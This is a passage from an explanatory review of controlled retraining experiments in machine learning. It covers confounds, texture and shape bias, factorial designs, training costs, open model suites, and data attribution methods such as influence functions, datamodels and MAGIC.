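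One 2026 map does include full-sized language models, but its axes are internal measurements rather than training conditions. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) studied eight trained models with 28 to 48 layers. One axis is how easily one could tell from a word's representation which document it came from, and the other is the number of directions in which representations vary within a document. All eight models settled in the same small region by their later layers. Copies with random weights mostly drifted away, either towards representations that were all nearly alike or towards noise.

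This separates trained networks from untrained ones, but it doesn't connect a training condition to a mechanism. The eight models came from four institutions with different data and recipes and still ended up in the same place, so we can't infer a model's recipe from its position. Song and colleagues also followed one model with 1.4 billion weights through its training, using the training step as the condition that varied. To explain a mechanism this way, researchers would have to train models of that size on datasets that differ in a known way, such as the number of tasks, and look for a boundary between the models.

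## What else changes when one part of training is changed?

Two training sets that differ in one known way, such as their number of tasks, nearly always differ in other ways too. If the total amount of text stays the same, the set with more tasks has fewer examples of each. If the number of examples per task stays the same, it has more text. Either difference is a confound. Adding a control condition for each side effect helps separate the effects, while training with more seeds only measures their combined effect more precisely.

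### When documents disappear

Suppose a language model answers 70% of a set of medical questions correctly. Researchers delete every document that contains a term from a list of medical words, which is a tenth of the training text, and train a new model on the rest. It scores 40%, so the medical documents seem to be worth 30 points. But the new model has also read a tenth less text, and models that read less do worse at most things. The researchers therefore train a third model on text from which they have deleted a random tenth, and it scores 65%. The drop splits into two parts:

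$$70 - 40 = (70 - 65) + (65 - 40) = 5 + 25.$$

Five points come from having less text, and 25 come from the content the researchers removed. If each score is an average over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 3 points between seeds, the standard error of the 25 is $3\sqrt{2/5} \approx 1.9$, so the true figure is probably between 21 and 29. Noise in the control adds as much to this error as noise in the edited runs, so the control needs as many seeds.

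The 25-point difference still reflects more than the loss of medical facts. The deletion made words like "chronic" and "dose" rarer, so the new model may have trouble reading the questions. It also removed a lot of biology. A stricter control deletes the same amount of other scientific text with similar word frequencies. If the model trained without that text scores 58%, only 18 of the 25 points are due to removing the medical documents in particular.

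Replacing the documents with unrelated ones of the same length, as in the OLMo 2 experiments, keeps the amount of text constant. The secure-code dataset in the work on emergent misalignment was also a matched substitute, since it contained similar programming without the security flaws.

Researchers also need questions that the medical deletion should not affect, such as questions on French history. If history scores fall from 72% to 68% after both the medical and the random deletion, the two deletions did equal general damage. If history scores fall further after the medical deletion, some of the 25 points come from general damage too.

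A word list also misses paraphrases. A page about a grandmother's remedy for a bad chest may contain none of the listed terms. If many such pages remain in the training data, the 25 points understate what the model learned from medical text. To estimate how much medical text the filter misses, researchers can write a few hundred paraphrases of medical statements and count how many it catches.

### Why do image classifiers prefer texture?

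Changing a network's training pictures raises the same problems, and researchers have tested one such explanation with most of these controls. Geirhos and colleagues had used pictures with conflicting clues to reveal the preference for texture. They attributed it to ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which most such networks train, because local texture is enough to identify most of the objects in it. When they retrained ResNet-50 on repainted pictures, it relied mostly on shape.

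They also checked that repainting had removed the texture cues to a photograph's category. A network that can see only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right category among its five best guesses for 70% of ordinary photographs, but for only 10% of repainted ones. But repainting also changes colours and contrast, and the retrained network was worse at ordinary photographs, classifying 60.2% correctly compared with 76.1% for the original network. The experiment also doesn't show which part of ordinary training creates the preference for texture.

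Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, varied the parts separately. They measured

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{s}{s+t},$$

where $s$ and $t$ are the shares of conflict pictures that a network labels by shape and by texture. They started with *augmentation*, the routine changes that training software makes to each picture before the network sees it. Standard software cuts out a random piece, sometimes as little as 8% of the picture, and enlarges it. A small piece of a dog often shows fur and no outline. Hermann and colleagues made the cropping milder and added distortions, one after another:

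| Training pictures for ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Labelled by shape | Labelled by texture | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| + milder cropping | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| + distortions on more pictures | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
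| + three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The last network relied on shape most of the time, though it saw no repainted pictures in training. A graded series like this is harder to explain as a quirk of one training recipe than a single contrast would be.

Switching to a contrastive objective can also change the data augmentation. A ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR, a contrastive method that uses heavy augmentation, had a shape bias of 37.0%, against 21.9% for one trained to name objects. When Hermann and colleagues gave the naming network the same augmentation, its shape bias was 40.4%. So the augmentation accounts for the whole gain, and the contrastive objective itself may have lowered shape bias by about three percentage points.

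Architecture made little difference. A ResNet-50 with attention in place of convolution had a shape bias of 20.2%, close to the 23.2% of an ordinary ResNet-50. When trained to sort conflict pictures, AlexNet and ResNet-50 also learned to sort them by shape at least as easily as by texture. After these experiments, the best explanation of the bias included both the photographs and what the training software does to them.

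A similar control works when the side effect is itself a candidate cause. *Neurally guided* networks, which train partly on brain recordings, resist deliberately misleading pictures better than ordinary networks, and they also rely on a different range of fine and coarse detail. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* describes networks trained to have only that shift, and their internal representations did not become more like the human brain's.

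### Comparing networks that are equally good

In the table, accuracy falls as shape bias rises, so lower accuracy may explain the rise. It can't explain all of it, because the network trained with colour distortion and blur was as accurate as the standard one (76.8% against 76.6%) and had a shape bias 11 points higher. The other 31 or so points of the total rise came with a loss of accuracy, and the table can't show how many of those points would remain at equal accuracy.

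Researchers compare language models at equal loss by saving checkpoints from both training recipes and matching those with the same loss on neutral text, rather than those from the same training step. The matched checkpoints will have been trained on different amounts of text, though, and if a recipe produces the property by making the model better in general, matching removes part of the real effect. It is best to report the comparison both at equal loss and at equal training step.

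Networks with similar accuracy can differ in other ways. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested networks on pairs of pictures built from the same 16 square tiles, arranged, for example, as a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A network passes a pair only if it names both pictures correctly. A transformer trained to name objects passed 23.6% of the pairs, and one of the same size trained to match pictures with text passed 77.8%, although their accuracies on ImageNet were 76.4% and 75.0%. General competence can't explain that gap, but the two networks also learned from different data, so the objective, the data or both could be responsible.

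A related problem is that a learning rate that suits ordinary photographs may not suit distorted ones, which makes the new recipe look worse than it is. In the texture case, the settings also affected the property itself. When Hermann and colleagues changed the learning rate and weight decay, shape bias and accuracy traded off much as they had with the distortions. Researchers can control for this by tuning each recipe separately, with the same number of trials, and picking the settings by accuracy on ordinary pictures. Picking them by shape bias would repeat the mistake that critics saw in the grid-cell work.

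An earlier study trained networks of up to six layers to judge whether shapes in a picture were the same. They did badly, and the researchers concluded that the task probably needs feedback connections like the brain's. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) gave the task to ResNet-50, which is far deeper and has no feedback. It did well with 28,000 training pictures instead of a million, so the small networks' failure was weak evidence that the task needs feedback. But ResNet-50 had already been trained on ImageNet, so its size may not be the only reason it succeeded.

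### Does the test measure the same thing in every network?

Shape bias is the number of pictures a network labels by shape, divided by the number it labels by either shape or texture, so it can rise just because the network labels fewer by texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network that labels 8% of the pictures by shape and 2% by texture gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. In the experiments by Hermann and colleagues, augmentation did increase labelling by shape, since that share more than tripled. But in the same experiments, training ResNet-50 to tell which way up a picture is, instead of naming the object, raised shape bias from 21.9% to 32.3% mainly because the share labelled by texture fell from 48.2% to 29.8%. The share labelled by shape barely moved, from 13.5% to 14.2%. The network had mostly got worse,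 and its accuracy on ordinary photographs was only 44.4%.

The choice of test items can also favour one of the systems being compared. Funke and colleagues re-examined a study that had cropped photographs until most people could no longer name the object. At the last crop, people's success fell by 0.71 and the machines' by only 0.14, which seemed to show a deep difference. But the study had chosen crops at the point where people began to fail. When Funke and colleagues searched instead for the smallest crops that a network could recognise, its success fell by 0.99 at the next crop. In the same way, test questions chosen because the unedited model gets them right will bias the comparison in that model's favour.

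Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the conflict pictures. The borrowed texture covers the background as well as the object, so the pictures contain more texture than shape. They add that people in the original study answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues removed one clue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away the texture, but only 28% when they cut the pictures into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces. People kept 98% and 76%. On this evidence, the network depends mainly on small, local shapes.

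The two results are compatible. A network may follow texture when texture and shape conflict, and still manage without texture when shape is available. The shuffling test has its own weakness when the training recipe changes. With a modern recipe, the same architecture kept 62% of its accuracy on shuffled pictures. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some training methods, such as blanking out parts of a picture, resemble the shuffling. So the improved score may partly reflect familiarity with damaged pictures.

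Doshi and colleagues' tile test further limits what we can conclude from the original result. Training on repainted pictures greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on the tile score. *Adversarial training*, which uses pictures with tiny changes chosen to fool the network, had similar results. Stronger changes increased shape bias more but didn't change the tile score. These networks had learned to ignore texture, which is different from learning how the parts of an object fit together.

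Kim and colleagues used adversarial training as a control, expecting it not to change how much a network uses shape. They built a new set of pictures in which people could easily recognise both shape and texture, and tested 32 versions of ResNet-50. The old test showed a large shift towards shape after adversarial training, and the new one showed none. For other recipes meant to promote shape, the new test showed the expected increase every time and the old one only sometimes. This is reasonable evidence for the new test, and the agreement with the tile test strengthens it, but it depends on the researchers' expectations, and nobody knows for certain that adversarial training doesn't affect the use of shape. On the new pictures, a standard ResNet-50 hardly prefers texture (0.49, against 0.77 on the old ones).

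As of 2026, the finding that standard networks follow texture on the original conflict pictures still stands, but it implies much less than people thought in 2019. Conflict tests remain in use, and *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that guiding training with language shifts networks towards shape on such pictures. To interpret a result like that, readers need the shares of shape and texture answers as well as the ratio.

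With this many tests to choose from, a researcher can easily find one that favours a new recipe. If a recipe does nothing and four independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19%. *Preregistration* guards against this. Before training anything, the researchers publish a dated plan that fixes the hypothesis, the test, the tuning, the number of seeds and the analysis. They can still explore, but readers can tell which comparisons were planned. Preregistration could have helped in research on texture bias, where *BiasBed* (Kalischek, Daudt and colleagues, 2022) applied strict significance tests to published remedies and found that some did not significantly reduce the bias.

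### Varying two things at once

A contrast between two recipes gives the effect of one change with everything else held at particular values. With another architecture, the same change may do something different, which statisticians call an *interaction*. To measure it, researchers use a *factorial design*, in which they train networks under every combination of the conditions. With two kinds of data and two architectures there are four combinations, and the interaction is

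$$(y_{11} - y_{01}) - (y_{10} - y_{00}),$$

where $y_{11}$ is the average score with the new data and the new architecture, $y_{01}$ the score with the old data and the new architecture, and so on. It is the effect of the data in the new architecture minus its effect in the old one. Since four averages contribute noise instead of two, detecting an interaction takes about $32/d^2$ runs per combination, twice as many as a simple difference of the same size.

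Hermann and colleagues combined objectives with architectures. Their shape biases were:

| What the network learned to do | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Name the object | 29.8% | 21.9% |
| Tell which way up the picture is | 47.0% | 32.3% |
| Respond alike to altered copies of a picture | 29.9% | 14.4% |

The paper describes the two effects as largely independent because the objectives rank in a similar order in both columns. But the sizes of the effects differ. Learning from altered copies left AlexNet's shape bias unchanged but lowered ResNet-50's by 7.5 points, so an experiment with AlexNet alone would have missed the drop.

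Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, used a factorial design with three conditions. They trained ResNet-50 on pictures that changed over training as a child's eyesight does, starting out blurry, pale and low in contrast. With all three changes, shape bias was 0.85, against 0.34 for ordinary training. To find out which change mattered, they trained networks on all seven combinations. Developing contrast gave 0.73, developing sharpness alone gave only 0.41, and sharpness and colour together gave 0.44. If the 0.73 is for contrast alone, the interaction between contrast and the other two is

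$$(0.85 - 0.73) - (0.44 - 0.34) = 0.02,$$

so the effects roughly add up. Most earlier work had looked only at blur, which turns out to be a minor part. Each combination had a single seed, however, so 0.02 can't be told apart from chance.

The study also controls well for other confounds. When Lu and colleagues presented the same distortions in a random order, shape bias was lower, so the order matters as well as the distortions. One version of the recipe produced twice the shape bias of ordinary training and slightly higher accuracy (65.0% against 63.0%), so a general loss of skill can't explain the increase in shape bias. The gain also appeared on a different test, which used abstract shapes hidden in scenes. Networks trained with the strongest version of the recipe found 36% of the shapes, compared with 9% after ordinary training and 14% after training on repainted pictures.

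Interactions can reverse an effect. *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (2026) studied networks that label every pixel in pictures from infrared car cameras. Repainting the computer-generated training pictures usually shifted the networks towards shape, but the size and direction of the shift depended on the architecture and the kind of repainting. On the old conflict pictures, Kim and colleagues found that networks that preferred texture were more accurate among those with one architecture and different training, but networks that preferred shape were more accurate among those with different architectures and the same kind of training. On the new pictures, networks that preferred shape were more accurate in both comparisons, so the apparent interaction may have come from the test.

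Because the number of combinations grows quickly, some researchers look for matched comparisons among existing networks. *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) made controlled comparisons among 224 models to see what makes networks resemble the human visual system. Many of the models predicted brain responses about equally well, although their internal representations clearly differed. Conwell and colleagues suspect that the usual methods of linking networks to brains are too flexible. If so, a factor that seems to make no difference may matter. This possibility also weakens the common finding, which *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* reports from earlier work, that data and objective often matter more than architecture for resemblance to brains.

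Public models also rarely cover every combination of size, amount of training and type of data. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) avoids this problem by training new versions of one network, DINOv3, that vary independently in size, amount of training and type of picture, including satellite and biological images. Researchers can then check whether the type of picture matters more in a large network than in a small one.

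## What do controlled retraining experiments cost, and can the cost be cut?

A factorial design with three conditions, two versions of each, and five seeds per combination requires training 40 networks. Whether that is affordable depends mostly on the size of the networks.

Training a language model takes about

$$C \approx 6\,N\,D$$

arithmetic operations, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens the model reads. To predict the next token, the model uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition. Backpropagation takes about twice as much work again, which makes six operations per weight per token.

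A model with one billion weights that reads 100 billion tokens therefore needs about $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations. If a graphics chip performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, the run takes 1.5 million seconds, or about 420 hours on one chip (*GPU-hours*). *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the research institute Ai2, assumes a price of $2 per H100-hour.

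| | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights, 100 billion tokens, one run | 420 | $830 |
| The same, 40 runs | 17,000 | $33,000 |
| 70 billion weights, 15 trillion tokens, one run | 4.4 million | $8.8 million |
| The same, 40 runs | 175 million | $350 million |

A university group could pay for the second row. Hardly anyone would pay for the last one to explain a bias.

Actual costs are higher than the formula predicts. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix sources of training text, reports 233 GPU-hours to train a model with one billion weights on 32 billion tokens, where the formula gives 133. At that speed the 40 small runs would cost about $58,000. The study's experiments took about 34,000 GPU-hours, but preliminary work and failed jobs brought the whole project to about 51,000. A budget for a retraining experiment should probably add 50% to the estimate for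 the planned runs.

Ai2's flagship model, Olmo 3 with 32 billion weights, is at the expensive end of the scale. Going from the start of training to the evaluation of its first reasoning version took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s. That comes to $2.75 million for one model with one seed.

The cost of training small models is falling, though. According to the title of *Puro-2B* (2026), a "poor lab" trained a model of about two billion weights on consumer graphics cards for less than $5,090.

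### Using models that someone else has trained

Researchers can avoid the cost of training if another group has already trained the networks they need. A *model suite* is a family of networks trained in a documented, matched way and released for comparison. Most public models don't meet this definition. *Puro-2B* separates *open-weight* releases, which include the finished network, from *open-recipe* releases, which also include the data (or a way to rebuild it), the code and the settings. Outsiders can't reconstruct a training run without the exact text, its order and the full training state. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) examined the documentation of 41 models from 17 families, up to August 2026, and classed 14 as reproducible and 27 as open-weight only.

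Pythia, the suite used in several experiments on bias and seeds, has eight sizes between 70 million and 12 billion weights. All were trained on the same text in the same order, for 143,000 steps of 1,024 sequences each. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) and *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) list 154 checkpoints per model, at step 0, at every power of two up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. This makes Pythia useful for testing when a property appears and whether it appears at every size.

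Comparing the Pythia models can't show why they share a property. If all eight prefer male pronouns for engineers, the cause could be the text, the objective or the architecture, because all eight share them. The effect of size is also hard to isolate. Each model reads about 300 billion tokens, which is roughly 4,300 tokens per weight for the smallest model and 25 for the largest. A property that appears only in the large models might come from their capacity or from their having read far fewer tokens per weight. To tell these apart, researchers need models that vary in size and in amount of text separately.

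Users of a suite also have to check that its runs match their descriptions. Pythia's 160-million-weight model has extra runs meant to change only the starting weights and others meant to change only the data order. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) compared the released checkpoints and concluded that the runs labelled as having new starting weights are instead "a perturbed reproduction" of the original model. Even so, by the end of training these runs had drifted about as far from the original as the runs with a new data order. Someone who used the two sets to separate the effects of starting weights and data order would have got a meaningless answer.

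Ai2's OLMo models are the main suite for questions about training stages. OLMo 2 comes in sizes of 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion weights, and Olmo 3, released in November 2025 and updated to 3.1 in December, in 7 and 32 billion. Ai2 released checkpoints from the original training and the model after each later stage (listed in *Answering in the User's Variety*, 2026). The later stages are fine-tuning on example answers, training on people's preferences between answers, and, in some versions, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

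*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) depends on such a series because testing whether post-training makes models invent more references requires the model from before post-training. Companies with closed models offer only the finished model, so comparing those models can't separate the effect of post-training from the other differences between them. Comparing a series of stages narrows the cause down to one stage, but it doesn't show what in that stage was responsible, since the data, the objective and the learning rate all change at once.

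The OLMo releases include the optimiser state, which Nadkarni and colleagues needed for their repeated runs. But the checkpoints of the smaller OLMo 2 model were too far apart for them, so they retrained it from scratch for 10,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 500. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses a separate release that now covers that model's early training.

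The newest suite, described in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026), has five fully open models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights, meant for researchers with modest computers. According to *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026), from the Japanese news site oaoage, the suite includes 1,707 checkpoints, and all the models have four recurrent layers before every layer of full attention. By the formula, training a network of the smallest size on 100 billion tokens would take about 115 GPU-hours, or $230. In practice, recurrent layers of this type add some overhead. In *LinMix*, training with them took about 1.5 times as long at 100 million weights and 1.2 times as long at one billion.

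Olmicro again varies only size. Olmo Hybrid, an open model with 7 billion weights that Ai2 released in March 2026, could be used to study architecture because it combines attention with recurrent layers. Comparing it with an ordinary OLMo model would be fair only if both had the same data, settings and amount of training. Amber and Crystal, two models with 7 billion weights each from the LLM360 project, can be used to study the effect of data. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses them because Amber learned mostly from ordinary prose and Crystal from a mixture heavy in code. With only one model of each kind, a difference between them could also come from the random seed.

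Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) designed the *EvoLM* suite for controlled comparisons. They trained more than 100 models, mainly with 1 and 4 billion weights, on public text and varied one stage at a time: between 10 and 320 billion tokens of general web text, up to 50 billion tokens of mathematical text, then different amounts of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They released the models, the code and the data for every stage. Researchers can use the suite to study questions they can't study with Pythia and OLMo, such as how the benefit of reinforcement learning depends on earlier training on mathematical text. Qi and colleagues found that without this text, reinforcement learning could leave a model worse than fine-tuning alone, and that its benefit grew as they added more.

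### Branching, fine-tuning and small stand-ins

If no suite contains the right contrast, researchers have to train networks themselves, but not always from the beginning.

*Branching* means copying a checkpoint and continuing training under different conditions. Suppose the three conditions in the 40-run design can all wait until the last tenth of training. The researchers then train five networks, one per seed, through the first 90%, and make eight branches from each:

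$$5 \times 375 + 40 \times 42 \approx 3{,}600 \text{ GPU-hours},$$

about a fifth of the original 17,000. They should not save more by growing all 40 branches from a single trunk, because that would amount to one seed. Branches from an early checkpoint are cheaper still if researchers stop them soon. Nadkarni and colleagues repeated 150 steps of the larger OLMo 2 model, whose full run lasted more than 928,000.

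A change made late in training may not have the same effect as the same change made throughout. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, found that by the end of the first pass through the data, the Pythia models had forgotten many of their early training sequences and remembered the latest ones best. They suspect this is because the learning rate falls during training, so large early steps overwrite what the model learned before, while small late steps leave it in place. The pronoun swaps in the last 7% of Pythia's training may therefore have had more influence than their share of the text would suggest. A late change can also have less influence than its share would suggest, if the habit is already so well established that the change hardly affects it.

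The falling learning rate causes a second problem. Networks often improve as the rate comes down, so a checkpoint taken mid-run, while the rate is still high, can perform worse than a network that finished training on the same number of tokens. Qi and colleagues think this confounds studies that treat intermediate checkpoints as smaller training runs. They gave each of their models a complete schedule and studied only the final checkpoints, which takes more compute. Branching experiments can avoid the problem by letting every branch finish its own schedule. Branching also can't test changes that must be present from the first step, such as the number of layers.

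Fine-tuning takes far less compute than either. The emergent misalignment experiments used about 6,000 examples. If each is 500 tokens long, one pass through them with a model of 70 billion weights takes about $1.3 \times 10^{18}$ operations, or less than one GPU-hour, compared with 4.4 million GPU-hours to train the model from scratch. But the result can depend heavily on the starting model. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned several versions of one model on the same 100,000 solved problems. The version that had not been trained on extra mathematical text scored 6% on a test of school mathematics. One trained on 50 billion tokens of it scored 19%, and one trained on 42 billion tokens of it and 8 billion of general web text scored 21%. A researcher with only the first version might have concluded that the solved problems were useless.

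The third way to save compute is to train small models as *proxies* for large ones. In *LinMix*, training a model with 30 million weights took 0.2 GPU-hours. About 3,000 of these took some 700 GPU-hours, as much as three models with one billion weights. With so little compute per model, researchers can run dozens of seeds and hundreds of data mixtures.

Whether results from small models hold for a large one has to be tested. Lesci and colleagues found that Pythia models of different sizes had similar patterns of memorisation, so the pattern in the model with 12 billion weights could be predicted from the one with 410 million. Predictions from the models with 70 and 160 million weights were less accurate. Earlier work had found that those two trained unstably, so the problem may be specific to them rather than common to small models. Still, a proxy can evidently be too small to be reliable,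 and nobody knows the minimum size in advance.

The results of *EvoLM* include a case where the proxy gives the wrong ranking. Qi and colleagues put models of two sizes through the same later stages and tested them on mathematics, taking the majority answer out of 16 attempts:

| General web text read | 1 billion weights | 4 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 80 billion tokens | 14.1% | 13.2% |
| 160 billion tokens | 14.2% | 26.4% |

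At 80 billion tokens, model size seems to make no difference. Doubling the text doubles the large model's score but leaves the small model's unchanged. Someone who tested only the small model would have concluded that extra text doesn't help.

Researchers can extrapolate instead, by measuring the property at several sizes and extending the trend. If a bias score is 0.30 at 100 million weights, 0.36 at one billion and 0.42 at ten billion, a straight line over the logarithm of size gives 0.48 at a hundred billion. This works for smooth trends but fails where a property appears abruptly or where, as in the maps of in-context learning, the boundary between two behaviours moves with the width of the network. Researchers can test the method by predicting the result for the largest network they can train before training it. *LinMix* followed its proxies with full-sized runs, and ten models of 4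 billion weights took about half of the GPU-hours used for the reported experiments.

### Estimating the result without retraining

For changes to the data, researchers can also try to calculate what retraining would have done. The oldest tool for this is the *influence function*, which Dai and colleagues used to pick out sentences that teach grammar. At the end of training, the pulls of all the examples on the weights balance. If one example disappears, the rest no longer balance, and the weights slide until they do. For small shifts, the new weights are approximately

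$$\theta_{-i} \approx \theta + \frac{1}{N} H^{-1} g_i,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the finished weights and, as before, $N$ is the number of examples, $g_i$ is the gradient (or sensitivity) of the loss on example $i$, and $H$ is the curvature of the total loss. Where the loss is flat, the weights move further.

A network with one weight shows how well the formula can work. Suppose the weight is a guess at ten numbers that add up to 50, and the loss is half the squared error. The best guess is the average, 5. Suppose we then remove one of the numbers, 14. Its gradient is 5 − 14 = −9 and the curvature is 1, so the formula predicts a new guess of 5 − 9/10 = 4.1. The true answer is the average of the other nine numbers, 36/9 = 4.

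The formula is much less suited to neural networks. According to Lesci and colleagues, it assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, that its curvature is positive in every direction, and that training has reached the bottom. Language models typically meet none of these assumptions. The formula also doesn't apply partway through training, when the weights are not at a minimum.

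The standard test of such estimates is to remove random sets of examples, retrain each time, and compare the predicted losses on a test item with the actual ones. The score is a rank correlation, where 1 means that the method puts the retrained networks in the right order and 0 means that it does no better than guessing. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, ran this test on two of the best existing methods, one of which approximates the influence function. With 1% of the data removed, these methods scored about 0.25 on a small image network and did no better than guessing on a language model with two billion weights, fine-tuned on instructions. Their predictions were also of the wrong order of magnitude.

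This seems to conflict with the grammar study, where removing the highest-scoring sentences did far more damage than removing random ones, but the tasks differ. Dai and colleagues needed scores that were right on average over the 60,000 top-scoring sentences, so errors in single scores may largely have cancelled out. Random 1% subsets are much alike, and ranking their small effects takes far more precision.

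Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, took the opposite approach and learned the effect of the data from a huge number of actual retrainings. They trained image networks on random subsets of the training pictures and recorded, for each test picture, the *margin*, which is the network's score for the right category minus its highest score for a wrong one. They then fitted a simple formula:

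$$\text{margin} \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i,$$

where $S$ is the set of training pictures the network saw and $\theta_i$ is what picture $i$ contributes. Despite ignoring every interaction between pictures, the formula predicted the average margins of new networks with a correlation above 0.99. It was also useful for deliberate removals. For half of the test pictures, taking out fewer than 200 chosen training pictures, 0.4% of the set, was enough to make networks get the answer wrong.

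Ilyas and colleagues trained about four million networks to fit datamodels, across two datasets and several subset sizes. In the main setting, they trained 300,000 networks, each on half of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. Each network took 17 seconds to train, so the total was only about 1,400 GPU-hours, and they could use the same networks for every test picture. For our language model of one billion weights, at 420 GPU-hours per run, 300,000 runs would cost about $250 million. Datamodels are therefore an option for small networks and a benchmark for the accuracy of methods that need less compute.

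MAGIC, the method that Ilyas and Engstrom propose, needs no pool of networks. It gives each training example a weight $w_i$ in the loss, normally 1, and asks how the final loss $f$ on a test item would change if that weight changed slightly. To find out, it goes backwards through the entire training run, step by step, and adds up the influence of each example along the way. The predicted effect of removing a set $S$ is

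$$\Delta f \approx -\sum_{i \in S} \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}.$$

It scored 0.96 on the image network and 0.97 on the language model where the older methods had failed. The calculation takes three to five times as long as training the network once and has to be repeated for every test item.

In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic, Ilyas and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 300 retrained networks and 500 test items per setting, and tried to reduce the computation required. One backward pass can measure any weighted sum of test items, so they chose informative sums and used them to estimate results for individual items.

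| What they trained | Data removed | One backward pass per test item | One pass per five test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image network, from scratch | 1% | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Image network, from scratch | 5% | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Language model, fine-tuning only | 1% | 0.995 | 0.55 |
| Language model, fine-tuning only | 5% | 0.996 | 0.55 |

The exact method works very well for fine-tuning and less well for a network trained from scratch. The version that uses less compute loses about half of the accuracy, but it still scores higher than Ilyas and Engstrom reported for older methods.

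The same property makes MAGIC more practical for a retraining experiment than the compute per item suggests. A researcher who wants to explain a model's average bias over 500 sentences needs only one pass for the average. For our model, that pass would take between 1,300 and 2,100 GPU-hours, at most an eighth of what the 40-run design needs, and it gives the effect of every training example at once. The outcome has to be a smooth quantity such as a loss, because the share of right answers changes in jumps.

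This method is not yet a substitute for retraining. The prediction extrapolates linearly from the full dataset, so it gets less accurate as more data is removed. It was clearly worse with 20% of the data removed, and removing every medical document could easily mean removing that much. The tests also removed examples at random, whereas a retraining experiment removes everything on one subject, where the effects of removing individual examples are least likely to add up. The method also requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the weights of examples, and many standard procedures do not. Ilyas and Engstrom can often fix this by starting from a network that has already trained for a few hundred steps, but the prediction then ignores the data from those steps. For language models, both papers tested only fine-tuning, not training from scratch.

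Both papers also fixed all the randomness, so the retrained networks shared their starting weights and data order. To learn what a training recipe usually produces, researchers would have to average the predictions over several seeds, and each seed would require more compute.

Lesci and colleagues needed only Pythia's existing checkpoints. They wanted to know how far a model had memorised each batch of its training text, but had no copy of the model that never saw the batch. They borrowed *difference-in-differences* from economics, where researchers use it to judge, say, a new law by comparing the trend in places that adopted it with the trend in places that did not. If batch $g$ enters training at step $g$, the estimate at a later step $c$ is

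$$\big(\bar Y_c(g) - \bar Y_{g-1}(g)\big) - \big(\bar Y_c(\infty) - \bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big),$$

where $\bar Y$ is the average log-probability the model gives to a set of sequences and $\infty$ marks sequences it never trained on. Suppose the batch goes from −5,000 to −4,800 while the unseen text goes from −5,050 to −4,900. The model improved by 200 on the batch, but by 150 on text it had not seen, so memorisation accounts for 50.

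The estimate depends on two assumptions. The first is that, if the model had not trained on the batch, its performance on the batch would have followed the same trend as its performance on the unseen text. The second is that the batch has no effect before the model trains on it. Both are plausible for shuffled text and much weaker than the assumptions influence functions require. Using about 14,000 training sequences and 2,000 unseen ones, Lesci and colleagues found that larger models memorised more and for longer, while the smallest had no lasting memorisation. They also found that a batch's position in training affected memorisation, which the original Pythia paper had not found, and they suggest that the results differ because the two studies measured memorisation differently. Their main analysis does not compare the estimates with models retrained without the batches, so the case for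 the method rests on its assumptions.

The method gives an average for a batch and measures only how well the model predicts text it has read, so it can't show whether the batch made the model more biased or better at grammar. Datamodels and MAGIC can address such questions, but only for changes in which examples a network sees and how much they count. The calculation behind MAGIC would in principle also work for a setting that can change by tiny amounts, such as the learning rate. Switching from convolution to attention, or from naming faces to detecting them, can't be done in tiny steps, so researchers still have to train the networks to make those comparisons.

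## What does a retraining contrast show about necessity, sufficiency and cause?

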